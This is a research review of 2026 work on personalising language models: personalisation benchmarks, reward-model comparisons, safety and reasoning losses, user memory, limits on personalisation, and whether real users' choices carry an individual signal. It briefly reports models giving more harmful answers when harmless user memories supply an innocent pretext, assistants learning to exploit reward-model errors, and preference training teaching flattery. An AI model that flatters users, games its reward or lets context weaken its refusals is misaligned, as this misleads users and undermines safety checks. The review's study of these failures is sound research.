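LaMP-QA measures whether an answer meets a need the person stated, which is closer to an assistant's job than copying their style. But the model has to guess that need, even though the person had already written it down. In practice, a user who had written such a description could include it in the question. Some of the methods compared in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) have a model predict the user's needs or intent before it answers.

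### Personalized RewardBench: two good answers, one of them unsuitable

*Personalized RewardBench* uses LaMP-QA's 2,830 test questions to evaluate reward models. Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that meets the person's listed needs and one that deliberately avoids them. In one example, the person needs advice on communicating with a supervisor. The first answer encourages a frank, structured conversation, while the second gives technical advice and ignores the relationship.

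Five people rated the answers from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote those with problems. The average ratings in the benchmark's three subject areas were:

| Answer | Factual accuracy | Relevance | Helpfulness | Meets the user's needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to meet the needs | 4.94–4.99 | 4.97–4.99 | 4.89–4.97 | 4.84–4.93 |
| Written to avoid them | 4.55–4.72 | 4.50–4.63 | 4.30–4.55 | 1.44–1.49 |

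The big difference is in the last column, as intended. General quality isn't quite equal, though. Helpfulness differs by about half a point, and a model might use that gap to pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user.

Without any information about the user, the best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash achieved on questions about lifestyle and personal development. This figure measures how far general good sense can go, though the model may also have had an advantage because it wrote the answers. Given the list of the user's needs, the same model was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the needs are enough to settle almost every pair. But they are hard to extract from old posts. Adding the raw posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. When a separate model first predicted the needs from the posts, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and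 in many cases did better than with no history.

The benchmark's designers also checked whether style alone could give away the right answer. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time, no worse than some of the reward models. But rewording all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so those models were probably responding mainly to content.

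An answer can meet someone's needs without being the one they would choose, and nobody showed these answers to the people who had asked the questions. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues instead looked for real cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus, since general good sense should be less useful there. They used these cases to identify six factors for judging personalised answers.

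### AlpsBench: remembering real conversations

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory of an assistant that has talked to someone for a long time. It uses 2,500 real conversations of 6 to 249 turns each from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The assistant has to extract facts and preferences, update them when something changes, find the relevant one later, and use it in an answer. People checked the memories and test questions, but language models wrote the questions and judged the answers.

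Finding a stored fact was the easiest part. Gemini-3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the right memory from among 1,000 irrelevant ones about 95% of the time, while a standard keyword search did so 21% of the time. Identifying what to store was much harder, especially when users only hinted at it. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 55% of the information users stated directly and 0.3% of what they implied.

The next table shows how often models correctly used the information they had. The last column shows whether a model can separate facts about the user from role-play. For example, if a middle-aged professional once played a student, the student's details don't belong on the professional's CV.

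| Model | Uses facts about the user | Follows preferences | Separates fact from role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 50% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with EverMemOS | 72% | 79% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with Mem0 | 26% | 41% | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 69% | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 58% | 84% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 28% | 18% | 73% |

EverMemOS and Mem0 are add-on memory systems. EverMemOS greatly improved the use of facts and preferences, but all seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues tested made GPT-4.1-mini worse at recognising role-play. Llama-4 Maverick may have avoided mistakes in the last column largely by ignoring the user's history. Of the seven models tested without an add-on memory system, it came second in that column and last in the other two.

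### Remembered information in the wrong place

Memory systems go wrong partly because of what they store. In AlpsBench's extraction test, EverMemOS captured 93% of the facts that people had verified, but only 5% of what it stored matched one of them. *OP-Bench* (2026) also finds that assistants retrieve memories even when none is relevant, and that models pay more attention to the retrieved text than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

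*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how such answers go wrong. In what it calls "advice inflation", the model answers a neutral question with a personal action plan. One answer mentioned the user's age and tight budget as an intern when neither mattered. In "unsolicited care provision", the model answers correctly but then adds unrelated guidance, such as mental health resources, because of something in the user's profile.

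A model may also invent personal details about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about a user and checked the claims in their personalised answers. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user went beyond the evidence. Some of these claims were stereotypes, so a system that never asks for someone's demographics can still treat them as a typical member of a group.

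LaMP-QA leaves out questions whose answers should be the same for everyone, so it can't detect needless personalisation of factual answers. An assistant that personalised every reply would lose no points for it, but would annoy a user who only wanted to know what a balance sheet shows.

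## The methods compared, and what they cost in safety and reasoning

Most researchers tested their own method on their own choice of users, so we can't rank the methods by comparing published figures. Dong and colleagues instead ran eight methods on the same three datasets. They also checked whether learning one person's tastes makes a reward model worse at things everybody needs, such as recognising a dangerous answer.

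### Eight approaches, three datasets

Two of the eight methods, an existing general-purpose reward model and a pooled model trained on the users' combined choices, use no personal information. The other six are a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that sees the user's ID in the prompt, learned user embeddings (Li and colleagues' method), VPL, GPO, and a language model that sees the user's three most relevant past choices. The reward models that Dong and colleagues trained for this comparison start from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

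The datasets contain many choices but very few users:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

With the most training data, the approaches predicted this share of choices correctly:

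| Approach | Personalized Soups | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Learned user embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |

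Learned embeddings performed best on every dataset, by up to six points over separate models. On Personalized Soups, where users disagree most, the embeddings beat the shared model with user IDs by 36 points. Including users' past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the language model's small size.

Separate models look like a strong baseline here partly because they were trained on so much data. The largest training sets ranged from 35,000 to 100,000 pairs, apparently for each user, which is far more than PRISM has for any user. With 1,000 pairs, separate models scored 74% on Personalized Soups, while learned embeddings scored 55%. On this dataset, sharing information between users helped only when there was plenty of data, even though it is supposed to help when each user has little.

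Newer comparisons use a similar design. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests reward models on PersonalLLM and two other sets of simulated users, with language models even smaller than Llama 2 7B.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the room for personalisation, meaning the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and people's consistency with their own choices. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the upper limit is 100%. The pooled model scores 49% on Personalized Soups and 74% on PersonalLLM, which leaves room of 51 and 26 points. Learned embeddings gained 37 points over the pooled model on Personalized Soups and 14 on PersonalLLM, about 73% and 54% of the room.

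On the Reddit summaries, learned embeddings gained only four points, although the room for improvement would be 90 − 64 = 26 points if people are 90% consistent, the same as on PersonalLLM. The pooled model's 64% is a misleading baseline here, because always giving the majority's choice would have scored 81% to 87%. Most of the pooled model's errors therefore concerned things the annotators agreed about. Measured from the majority's choice, the room for improvement is only three to nine points, which matches the small gain much better.

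The 90% ceiling is doubtful too. It comes from Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items on a questionnaire agree with each other. An alpha of 0.9 doesn't mean that people repeat 90% of their choices.

Gains were largest on the dataset with the most contested pairs and smallest on the one with the fewest, but with only three datasets this pattern is suggestive at best. A different measure of disagreement, the share of pairs with strong dissent, would predict larger gains on the Reddit summaries than on PersonalLLM, but PersonalLLM had the larger gains. The only dataset with real people also has the fewest contested pairs, so we can't tell whether low disagreement or human inconsistency limited the gains there.

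### New users and a user unlike the rest

Dong and colleagues tested the methods on new PersonalLLM users, with 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs each. GPO predicted 83% of their choices from 30 pairs and 85% from 100, as accurate as a separate model trained on the full data. The pooled model scored 74%, and training it further on the new user's pairs lowered its accuracy to 71–73%. This is the study's best evidence for meta-learning, but the users were perfectly consistent, and GPO did no better than the general reward model on the other two datasets.

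Average accuracy can hide a method's failure on unusual users. For the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, the pooled model predicted 35% of choices correctly. Learned embeddings reached 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%, but GPO fell below 50% for two of the other seven users. VPL's accuracy was identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, which is consistent with the posterior collapse that Lee and colleagues warn about.

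Learned embeddings still beat the pooled model by about ten points on average across the other seven users.

Dong and colleagues treat accuracy for the unusual user as a matter of fairness to minorities, which is a good reason to look beyond averages when the users are people. The unusual user here is a reward model. If it is the Beaver cost model, a method that is accurate for it may have learned to prefer harmful answers.

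### The loss on safety and reasoning tests

Dong and colleagues call a loss of general ability a "personalization tax". To measure it, they took the general reward model, which already judged safety and reasoning well, and trained it further on each dataset. They then tested it on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. The score is how often the reward model prefers the better one:

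| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Personalized Soups, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| Personalized Soups, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| Reddit summaries, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |

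The paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but in these averages, separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. They lost 20 points in ordinary chat.

The pooled models did worse than the separate ones on every test, whichever dataset they were trained on, so personalisation can't be the main cause of the loss. A likelier cause is further training on a narrow set of preferences, with nothing to preserve what the model had learned about safety. On Personalized Soups, the pooled model was also trained on choices that largely cancelled each other out.

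Some of the loss in chat may even show that personalization worked. A simulated user who wants unfriendly answers would rank replies differently from RewardBench, so an accurate model of that user should too. This explanation doesn't apply to the loss in safety, because none of the preferences in Personalized Soups concerns safety.

These experiments changed only reward models, and no assistant used the scores to write answers. A fall from 92% to 82% means the reward model scores the worse answer higher in 18 of every 100 safety pairs instead of 8. If a personal reward model only chooses among several answers from a well-behaved assistant, there may be no harmful answer to choose. The danger is greater if a developer trains the assistant with the reward model, because the assistant can learn to write answers that the model wrongly scores highly. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal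 rewards with a shared safety model that filters the answers, so that a mistake in one person's reward model matters less.

### Losses in the answers themselves

Several 2026 studies tested assistants' answers instead of reward scores. They mostly put personal information in the prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. This differs from Dong and colleagues' experiment but is closer to how companies personalise assistants.

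Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying result in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave five language models the same harmful requests with and without truthful, harmless memories of the user's life. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and to 25% to 29% with them, depending on the memory system. The rate rose for all five models, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 it more than doubled with every memory system.

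Guo and colleagues argue that the memories supply an innocent explanation for the request. In a further test on GPT-4o, the rate rose mainly when the memories and the request were about the same subject, so a longer prompt alone probably isn't the cause. Having the system check for this mistake before answering reduced the problem.

Personal information can also make factual answers worse. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students who asked a larger model, their teacher, about facts they didn't know. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history then gave 10.5% fewer correct answers, on average, than students whose teacher did not. Human students might notice errors that a small model accepts.

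Sun and colleagues reduce the loss by intervening inside the model as it answers:

1. They find the layer where the user's history most changes the probability of correct answers.
2. They train a classifier on the activity in that layer to estimate the risk, from 0 to 1, that the history is distorting a fact.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, the system removes the change that the history caused. Otherwise it makes a small adjustment, towards factual answers if the risk is above 0.5 and towards personal ones if it is below.

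The method and its variants raised the average of factual and personal accuracy by more than 50%. It needs access to the model's internal activity, so developers can't use it with a closed model hosted by another company.

A simpler remedy is to ask the model, before it answers, whether it needs the personal information. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested this after finding that profiles lowered accuracy on maths and knowledge questions by up to 4.3%. Asking this removed most irrelevant personal details but did much less to stop advice from narrowing. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned 87% of the options useful to a particular person when it had no personal information, and 39% when it had a profile and memories. With the extra question, it still mentioned only 45%. The models left out different useful options depending on the person's gender, age and health,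 though a shorter list may be better if it keeps the best options.

Training may avoid some of these losses. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) gives more weight in training to the words that matter most for personalisation, and reports slightly better scores on two general question-answering tests. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that a two-stage method improved robustness by an average of 25%.

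Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, instead train a model to give every social group the same facts in a different style. The reward for an answer is

correctness + a × fit with the group's preferred style − b × distance from the average correctness across groups

where a and b set the importance of each part. Suppose four groups ask the same question and three get the right answer. Average correctness is 0.75, so the penalty is 0.25b for each right answer and 0.75b for the wrong one. The wrong answer suffers most, but even the right ones earn less until everybody gets them. Nguyen and colleagues report smaller gaps between groups along with better accuracy and personalisation. However, their method decides what style people want from attributes such as age and gender, which are a weak guide to an individual's tastes.

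### Who should set the limits

These fixes assume that developers know which parts of an answer a user should be allowed to change. Most people would not object to a shorter explanation of a medicine's side effects, but few would accept a false one because the user likes it better. Between these cases, people disagree about how far a model should adapt and who should decide.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, argue that many benefits and risks have the same source. A more useful assistant may make people more dependent on it, and a more empathetic one may encourage them to reveal too much. They therefore want personalisation within limits, set at three levels:

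- **Law.** Some content, such as incitement to genocide, stays forbidden whatever the user wants.
- **The provider.** A company may rule out other behaviour that is legal but risky or contested. One company might allow far-right or far-left models, for example, and another only centrist ones.
- **The user.** Everything else is up to the individual, including style, reading level and what the model remembers.

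No level can override the one above it.

The case for giving users more authority starts from the "tyranny of the crowdworker" that Kirk and colleagues described in 2023. If a few paid raters and their employers can decide what a good answer is, the person asking should arguably have at least as much say. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues compared personalisation to letting social media users choose what they see, apart from the most harmful and illegal material.

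One reason for society to set limits on personalisation is that it can harm other people. A user could adapt a model to write abusive or fraudulent messages, and the victims have no say in that user's settings. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues cite, would allow personalisation until it harms someone else. The principle is easy to apply to fraud but harder to apply to polarisation, where the harm comes from millions of people hearing mostly what they already believe rather than from any single answer.

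Another argument for limiting personalisation is that people may choose things they would not want if they thought it over. Someone may repeatedly choose flattering answers and still regret the result, and training on preferences can teach a model to flatter. This argument can justify a great deal of interference with people's choices, so it needs evidence that personalisation itself causes the harm.

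One large experiment gives only limited support. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with an ordinary chatbot, one that remembered earlier sessions, or one given their answers to a survey. Over five days, people's sense of closeness to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly because of repeated use, though personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The study was too short to test for lasting dependence. It also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change over time could come from answering the same questions every day.

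The middle level of Kirk and colleagues' proposal seems the weakest. It leaves most contested questions to companies, although the power of a few developers over everyone's model was a main reason for personalising. Companies already use this power. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter restrictions on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. As Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, this version also must not suggest that it has feelings for the user. Many people would support such limits, but users and the public didn't set them.

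Users may also have less control than the settings imply. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 65 people, 96% of them without being asked. When one person requested bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. OpenAI has since changed the memory system, and users can turn it off, but a preference that a company infers and stores by itself is weak evidence of what the user has decided.

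User authority can also mean stricter limits, since some people need more protection than the law or the provider requires. *SafeCRS* (2026) trains a film recommender to respect each viewer's own safety constraints, and reports almost no violations and recommendations at least as good as GPT-4's. This protection requires information about the user, but Guo and colleagues found that such information can weaken a model's refusals. A developer could let personal information add restrictions but never remove them, for example by having a separate filter judge each request without access to stored information about the user.

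## Recorded choices of real users

Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight methods included only five real people, all judging summaries of Reddit posts. With larger records of real choices, researchers can test whether a person's own past choices predict their next one better than everyone's past choices do. Studies of these records seem to disagree, partly because they measure different things.

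### Community Alignment

People's choices can reveal their tastes only if the answers they are offered differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, their choices can't show who wanted a religious one.

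To find out how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to each everyday prompt. Three of the answers had been edited to express different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study varied much less. Their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, and nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

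Zhang and colleagues raised that share to 60% by asking a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. To test whether this variety helps a model learn, they had a judge model choose between answers to PRISM's prompts, always picking the one closer to a given value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on choices between PRISM's original answers hardly changed, and beat the model without fine-tuning only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on choices between the more varied answers won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. A method that finds no individual tastes in PRISM may therefore be failing because the answers were too alike.

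Community Alignment is the dataset they went on to collect with varied answers, from paid annotators who were separate from the 15,000 survey participants:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

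The shared prompts let researchers see directly where people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

### PersonalRewardBench and its filters

Ryan and colleagues, who developed SynthesizeMe, also assembled PersonalRewardBench from the choices of Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. (It is separate from *Personalized RewardBench*, which uses questions from StackExchange.) They wanted pairs on which personal taste matters, and applied three filters:

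1. Keep only people with at least five preference pairs.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini rate how much room each prompt leaves for personalisation, and drop the prompts that leave little.
3. Keep only pairs on which five language models, acting as judges, strongly disagree.

They also dropped PRISM pairs whose two ratings were less than 10% apart. The filtering left 131 of the 13,383 Arena users, with a median of seven pairs each, and 723 PRISM users, with a median of 22.

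The third filter selects pairs that are hard for language models, and people's tastes differ on only some of these. Suppose that of 100 pairs, 60 have a clear winner, 20 depend on taste and 20 are so close that people would choose at random. If the judges agree only on the clear cases, the filter keeps the other 40. A model with perfect information about everyone's tastes would get only 75% of these right, because people would choose at random on half of them. A model with no personal information would get about 50%. Low scores on the benchmark are therefore partly a result of how it was built.

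These are the scores with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, with margins of error of up to about six points on Arena and two on PRISM:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with demographics | n/a | 54.1% |
| Judge with the full SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
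| PAL, which describes users as mixtures of a few typical ones | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe personas | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Pooled reward model with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled reward model easily beat GPO, VPL and PAL, but Ryan and colleagues gave it an advantage by training it on the unfiltered datasets, which contain many more choices. The last three rows are a fairer test of whether personal information helps. Adding SynthesizeMe's personas or examples slightly improved the pooled model in three of six cases (three sizes of Llama model on each of the two datasets), always within the margin of error.

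The pooled model reached 68% on Arena without any personal information. Many of the pairs that passed the filter must therefore have an answer that most people prefer, even though the five judges split on them.

### Gains on PRISM and the error in LoRe

Other studies test their methods on different samples of PRISM, so only the gap within each row of this table is informative:

| Method | Personalised | Pooled model in the same study |
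|---|---|---|
| LoRe, as published | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| VRF | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 64.4% |
| SynthesizeMe personas added to a reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63.1% | 64.3% |

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba report that P-GenRM beat earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on personalised benchmarks, and that repeated and borrowed evaluations added a further 3%. The comparison is with the best previous results, so it doesn't isolate the value of knowing the user.

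LoRe's gain of 8.5 points is much larger than the others. Oddly, LoRe was exactly as accurate for new users as for those it had trained on, even though Bose and colleagues had fewer than four examples per person on average. PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 59.0% on new users.

Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error when they ran LoRe's released code. The code stored the chosen answer as text but the rejected answer as a list, which kept its square brackets and quotation marks when the code prepared the text for the reward model. The model could therefore identify the preferred answer by checking which one had no brackets. This worked equally well on training and test pairs, and for old and new users. LoRe's shared components all ended up detecting the same formatting, so they no longer represented different tastes.

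Accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model, when both answers were formatted the same way. Eldagla and colleagues also fixed an error in the code that was supposed to keep LoRe close to the original model's scoring layer. The code had loaded numbers from an unrelated layer.

The published accuracy was 71%, not 98%, and neither paper explains the difference. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence with LoRe's developers as confirming that the error affected the published results. The error doesn't obviously explain why LoRe beat the pooled model, since the brackets marked the rejected answer for every user and a pooled model could have used them too. Even so, LoRe's result on PRISM is no longer evidence that real people's choices contain a strong individual signal. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest the Reddit summary data, on which LoRe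 had a smaller lead.

### Separating shared taste from personal taste

Eldagla and colleagues developed their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), to measure how much the personal part of a model contributes. Like LoRe, it gives each user weights on shared reward components, but it splits the weights in two:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation

As in PReF, the weights can be negative. Training fits the components, shared weights and deviations together, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts.

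Suppose the shared weights on two components are (0.6, 0.4) and one user's deviation is (0.3, −0.5). The first of two answers scores 1 point higher on the first component and 2 points lower on the second. With the shared weights alone, the weighted difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the model predicts that the user will choose the second answer. The deviation adds 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, which raises the total to 1.1 and reverses the prediction. Personal deviations are useful if such reversals are right more often than wrong. To check, the researchers set every deviation to zero after training and compared the resulting accuracy with the full model's.

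The main test used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment. Each had at least 50 pairs, and the median was 225. The original reward model predicted 64.0% of their held-out choices. RBD reached about 67%, while the corrected LoRe fell to about 61%. LoRe had memorised its training pairs, getting 99.5% of them right.

All of RBD's gain came from the shared part. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, a loss of about six correct choices in 9,000. The margin reflects variation between repeated fits with different settings. It doesn't account for how the result might differ with another 200 annotators.

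Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether a real effect might be hidden. Removing the penalty on the deviations, which could have kept them too small to matter, made no difference (−0.0012, plus or minus 0.0024). Some people might have had too few choices to show an effect, so they also checked the 37 people with at least 250 pairs and found no gain.

They also fitted the shared part to 140 people and adapted it to 60 new ones:

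| Pairs from the new user | Shared part only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The shared model served new users slightly better, even after they had supplied 50 pairs. In another test, the researchers divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a model to each. One half's model predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own model did, 67.0% against 67.2%.

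The results on PRISM were similar. On one split of the data, the shared part predicted 63.3% of choices and the original reward model 59.0%. In the other-user control on both PRISM and Community Alignment, a model fitted to the user did no better than one fitted to someone else.

The shared taste isn't universal, though. The shared part learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, below the original reward model's 63.6% on the same pairs. Some of what the shared part had learned must be specific to PRISM's participants, prompts or answers. The researchers tried to identify what it had learned, but the results were inconclusive. It aligned weakly with qualities such as confidence and helpfulness, but these measurements depended on which language model had written the example texts. Changing that model reversed the direction of the measure for repetition.

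The main test removes the deviations only after training, so it doesn't rule out that they helped the shared part learn by absorbing individual quirks. A single direction fitted by ordinary logistic regression did do worse than RBD's shared part, scoring 64.9% against 70.5% on one split of Community Alignment. But RBD penalised the deviations so heavily in this fit that they could absorb little, so the gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two fits limited overfitting.

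### Whether the method would have found a signal

A null result means little if the method can't detect individual tastes. Eldagla and colleagues created their artificial users with conflicting tastes to check whether their method could. All 60 users judged answers from the same pool. If each had judged answers written specially for them, as in PERSONA, a model could have succeeded by recognising tailored text. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 percentage points.

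These users were easier to model than real people, because they never contradicted themselves and the test excluded pairs where they had no clear preference. The researchers therefore ran a second check on PRISM's real answers. They split the participants into two groups, assigned the groups opposite tastes, and altered the numerical representations of the answers so that the recorded choices reflected those tastes. With 15 pairs per person, RBD's accuracy rose from 54% without this planted signal to 83% with it.

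This shows that 15 pairs can be enough to find a strong preference that splits people into two groups. Real tastes may be weaker and more varied. Even among the artificial users, RBD matched only about half to their own taste rather than someone else's.

Eldagla and colleagues say they haven't shown that individual preferences are absent. They used two datasets and one reward model, and PRISM has few pairs per person. The choice of reward model could matter a good deal because RBD leaves that model frozen and works only with its internal summary of each answer. Developers train such models to predict what people in general prefer, so the summary may omit details that matter only to some users. Like PersonalLLM, RBD also keeps each person's weights the same for every prompt.

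### Other people's examples as a control

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) found an individual signal using a language model that reads examples of a person's judgements. Their 32 professional annotators compared answers from an Anthropic dataset. In one task they judged which answer was more helpful, and in the other which was more harmless. Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 judgements. Annotators could prefer either answer or choose "neutral".

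After judging, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers gave four language models between one and eight of an annotator's judgements, with or without these explanations and a log of mouse movements and clicks. The models then predicted that person's judgements on 60 other pairs.

For the control, they replaced the person's examples with another annotator's:

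| Examples | Harmlessness, own | Harmlessness, other people's | Helpfulness, own | Helpfulness, other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

With eight examples, predictions based on a person's own judgements beat those based on other people's by about four points on both tasks. He and colleagues take the growth of this advantage with more examples as a sign of real personalisation. It did grow on harmlessness, but on helpfulness it was already four points with one example. Part of that early advantage may arise because the researchers removed "neutral" as an option when predicting two helpfulness annotators who rarely chose it, which gave those predictions useful personal information that the control lacked.

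Always guessing a person's most common label, a simpler use of personal data, did about as well as the language models. It was 1.9 points more accurate on harmlessness and 4.2 points less accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Annotators disagreed with the majority label on 20% to 23% of items, and the models predicted the annotator's label on just over 36% of these. He and colleagues point out that always predicting the majority label would get none of them right. But random guessing among three labels would get 33%, so the models did only slightly better than chance. The models also departed from the majority more often when the annotator did. That could reflect personal taste, or items so ambiguous that people and models both gave scattered answers.

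Explanations improved the predictions more than any other kind of information. Adding them to the judgements raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Logs of mouse movements made the predictions worse. However, annotators needed about five minutes to explain a judgement that had taken them less than a minute to make.

### Model rankings for 115 people

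In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) appear to find far larger differences between people. They ranked up to 20 language models separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. They compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings in two ways. Elo, a system from chess, starts every model at 1,000 points and adjusts its rating slightly after each vote. The Bradley-Terry method fits the ratings to all the votes at once. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

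However, both figures come from the same votes. If people's tastes were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero, so the low figure must be due in large part to the method of calculation.

The users had submitted 59 different prompts on average, and some as few as 25. If each prompt led to one vote, 59 votes would give each of 20 models about six appearances, and 25 votes would give two or three. Bradley-Terry ratings can be unreliable with so little data. In the form the paper describes, which has no penalty on large ratings, a model that has won its only two comparisons gets an infinitely high rating and ranks above a model that has won nine out of ten. Elo would order these two models more sensibly, giving the first about 1,031 points and the second about 1,100 if their opponents all had 1,000.

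Even the Elo figure may not show much difference in taste. Suppose that everybody has the same tastes, and that a model one standard deviation above average beats an average model 65% of the time. The expected correlation between one person's ratings and the true ones is roughly

spread of true ratings / √(spread² + error²)

On the Bradley-Terry scale, the spread is 0.62. With six appearances per model, the error is about 0.86, which gives a correlation of 0.59. With two or three appearances, the error is about 1.3 and the correlation is 0.43. Ties and uneven match-ups would lower both correlations. So a correlation of about 0.43 is close to what sampling noise would produce if everyone agreed.

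The paper's confidence intervals show how precisely the average correlation is estimated from the 115 users, not how reliable each person's ranking is. A better check would be to split each user's votes in half and compare the rankings from the two halves. If a person's two rankings agree no better with each other than with other people's rankings, there is no evidence of personal taste.

Gârbacea and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict people's rankings from the topics and style of their prompts. The predictions had 12% to 35% less error than guessing the average ranking. But the researchers measured this on only 18 people, the same 18 they had used to choose the networks' design. Even if the result holds up, it may partly reflect the prompts rather than the people. A programmer and a novelist could rank models differently because they ask for different things, even if they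 would agree about any particular answer.

### How far the findings conflict

The main conflict that remains after accounting for sampling noise is between RBD, where the right person's data gave no advantage, and PersonaJudge, where it gave an advantage of about four points. Some of the difference probably comes from the "neutral" option. PersonaJudge's annotators chose it for 44% of harmlessness items and 31% of helpfulness items, while the language models hardly ever chose it when given no examples. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one also tended to do so on the other (correlation 0.73).

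A person's own examples may therefore have taught the model when that person sees no real difference between two answers. This would improve its predictions of a three-way label but wouldn't help it choose between the two answers, which is all that RBD predicts. The comparison with other people's examples covers only the three-way label, so it doesn't show which of these skills the examples improved.

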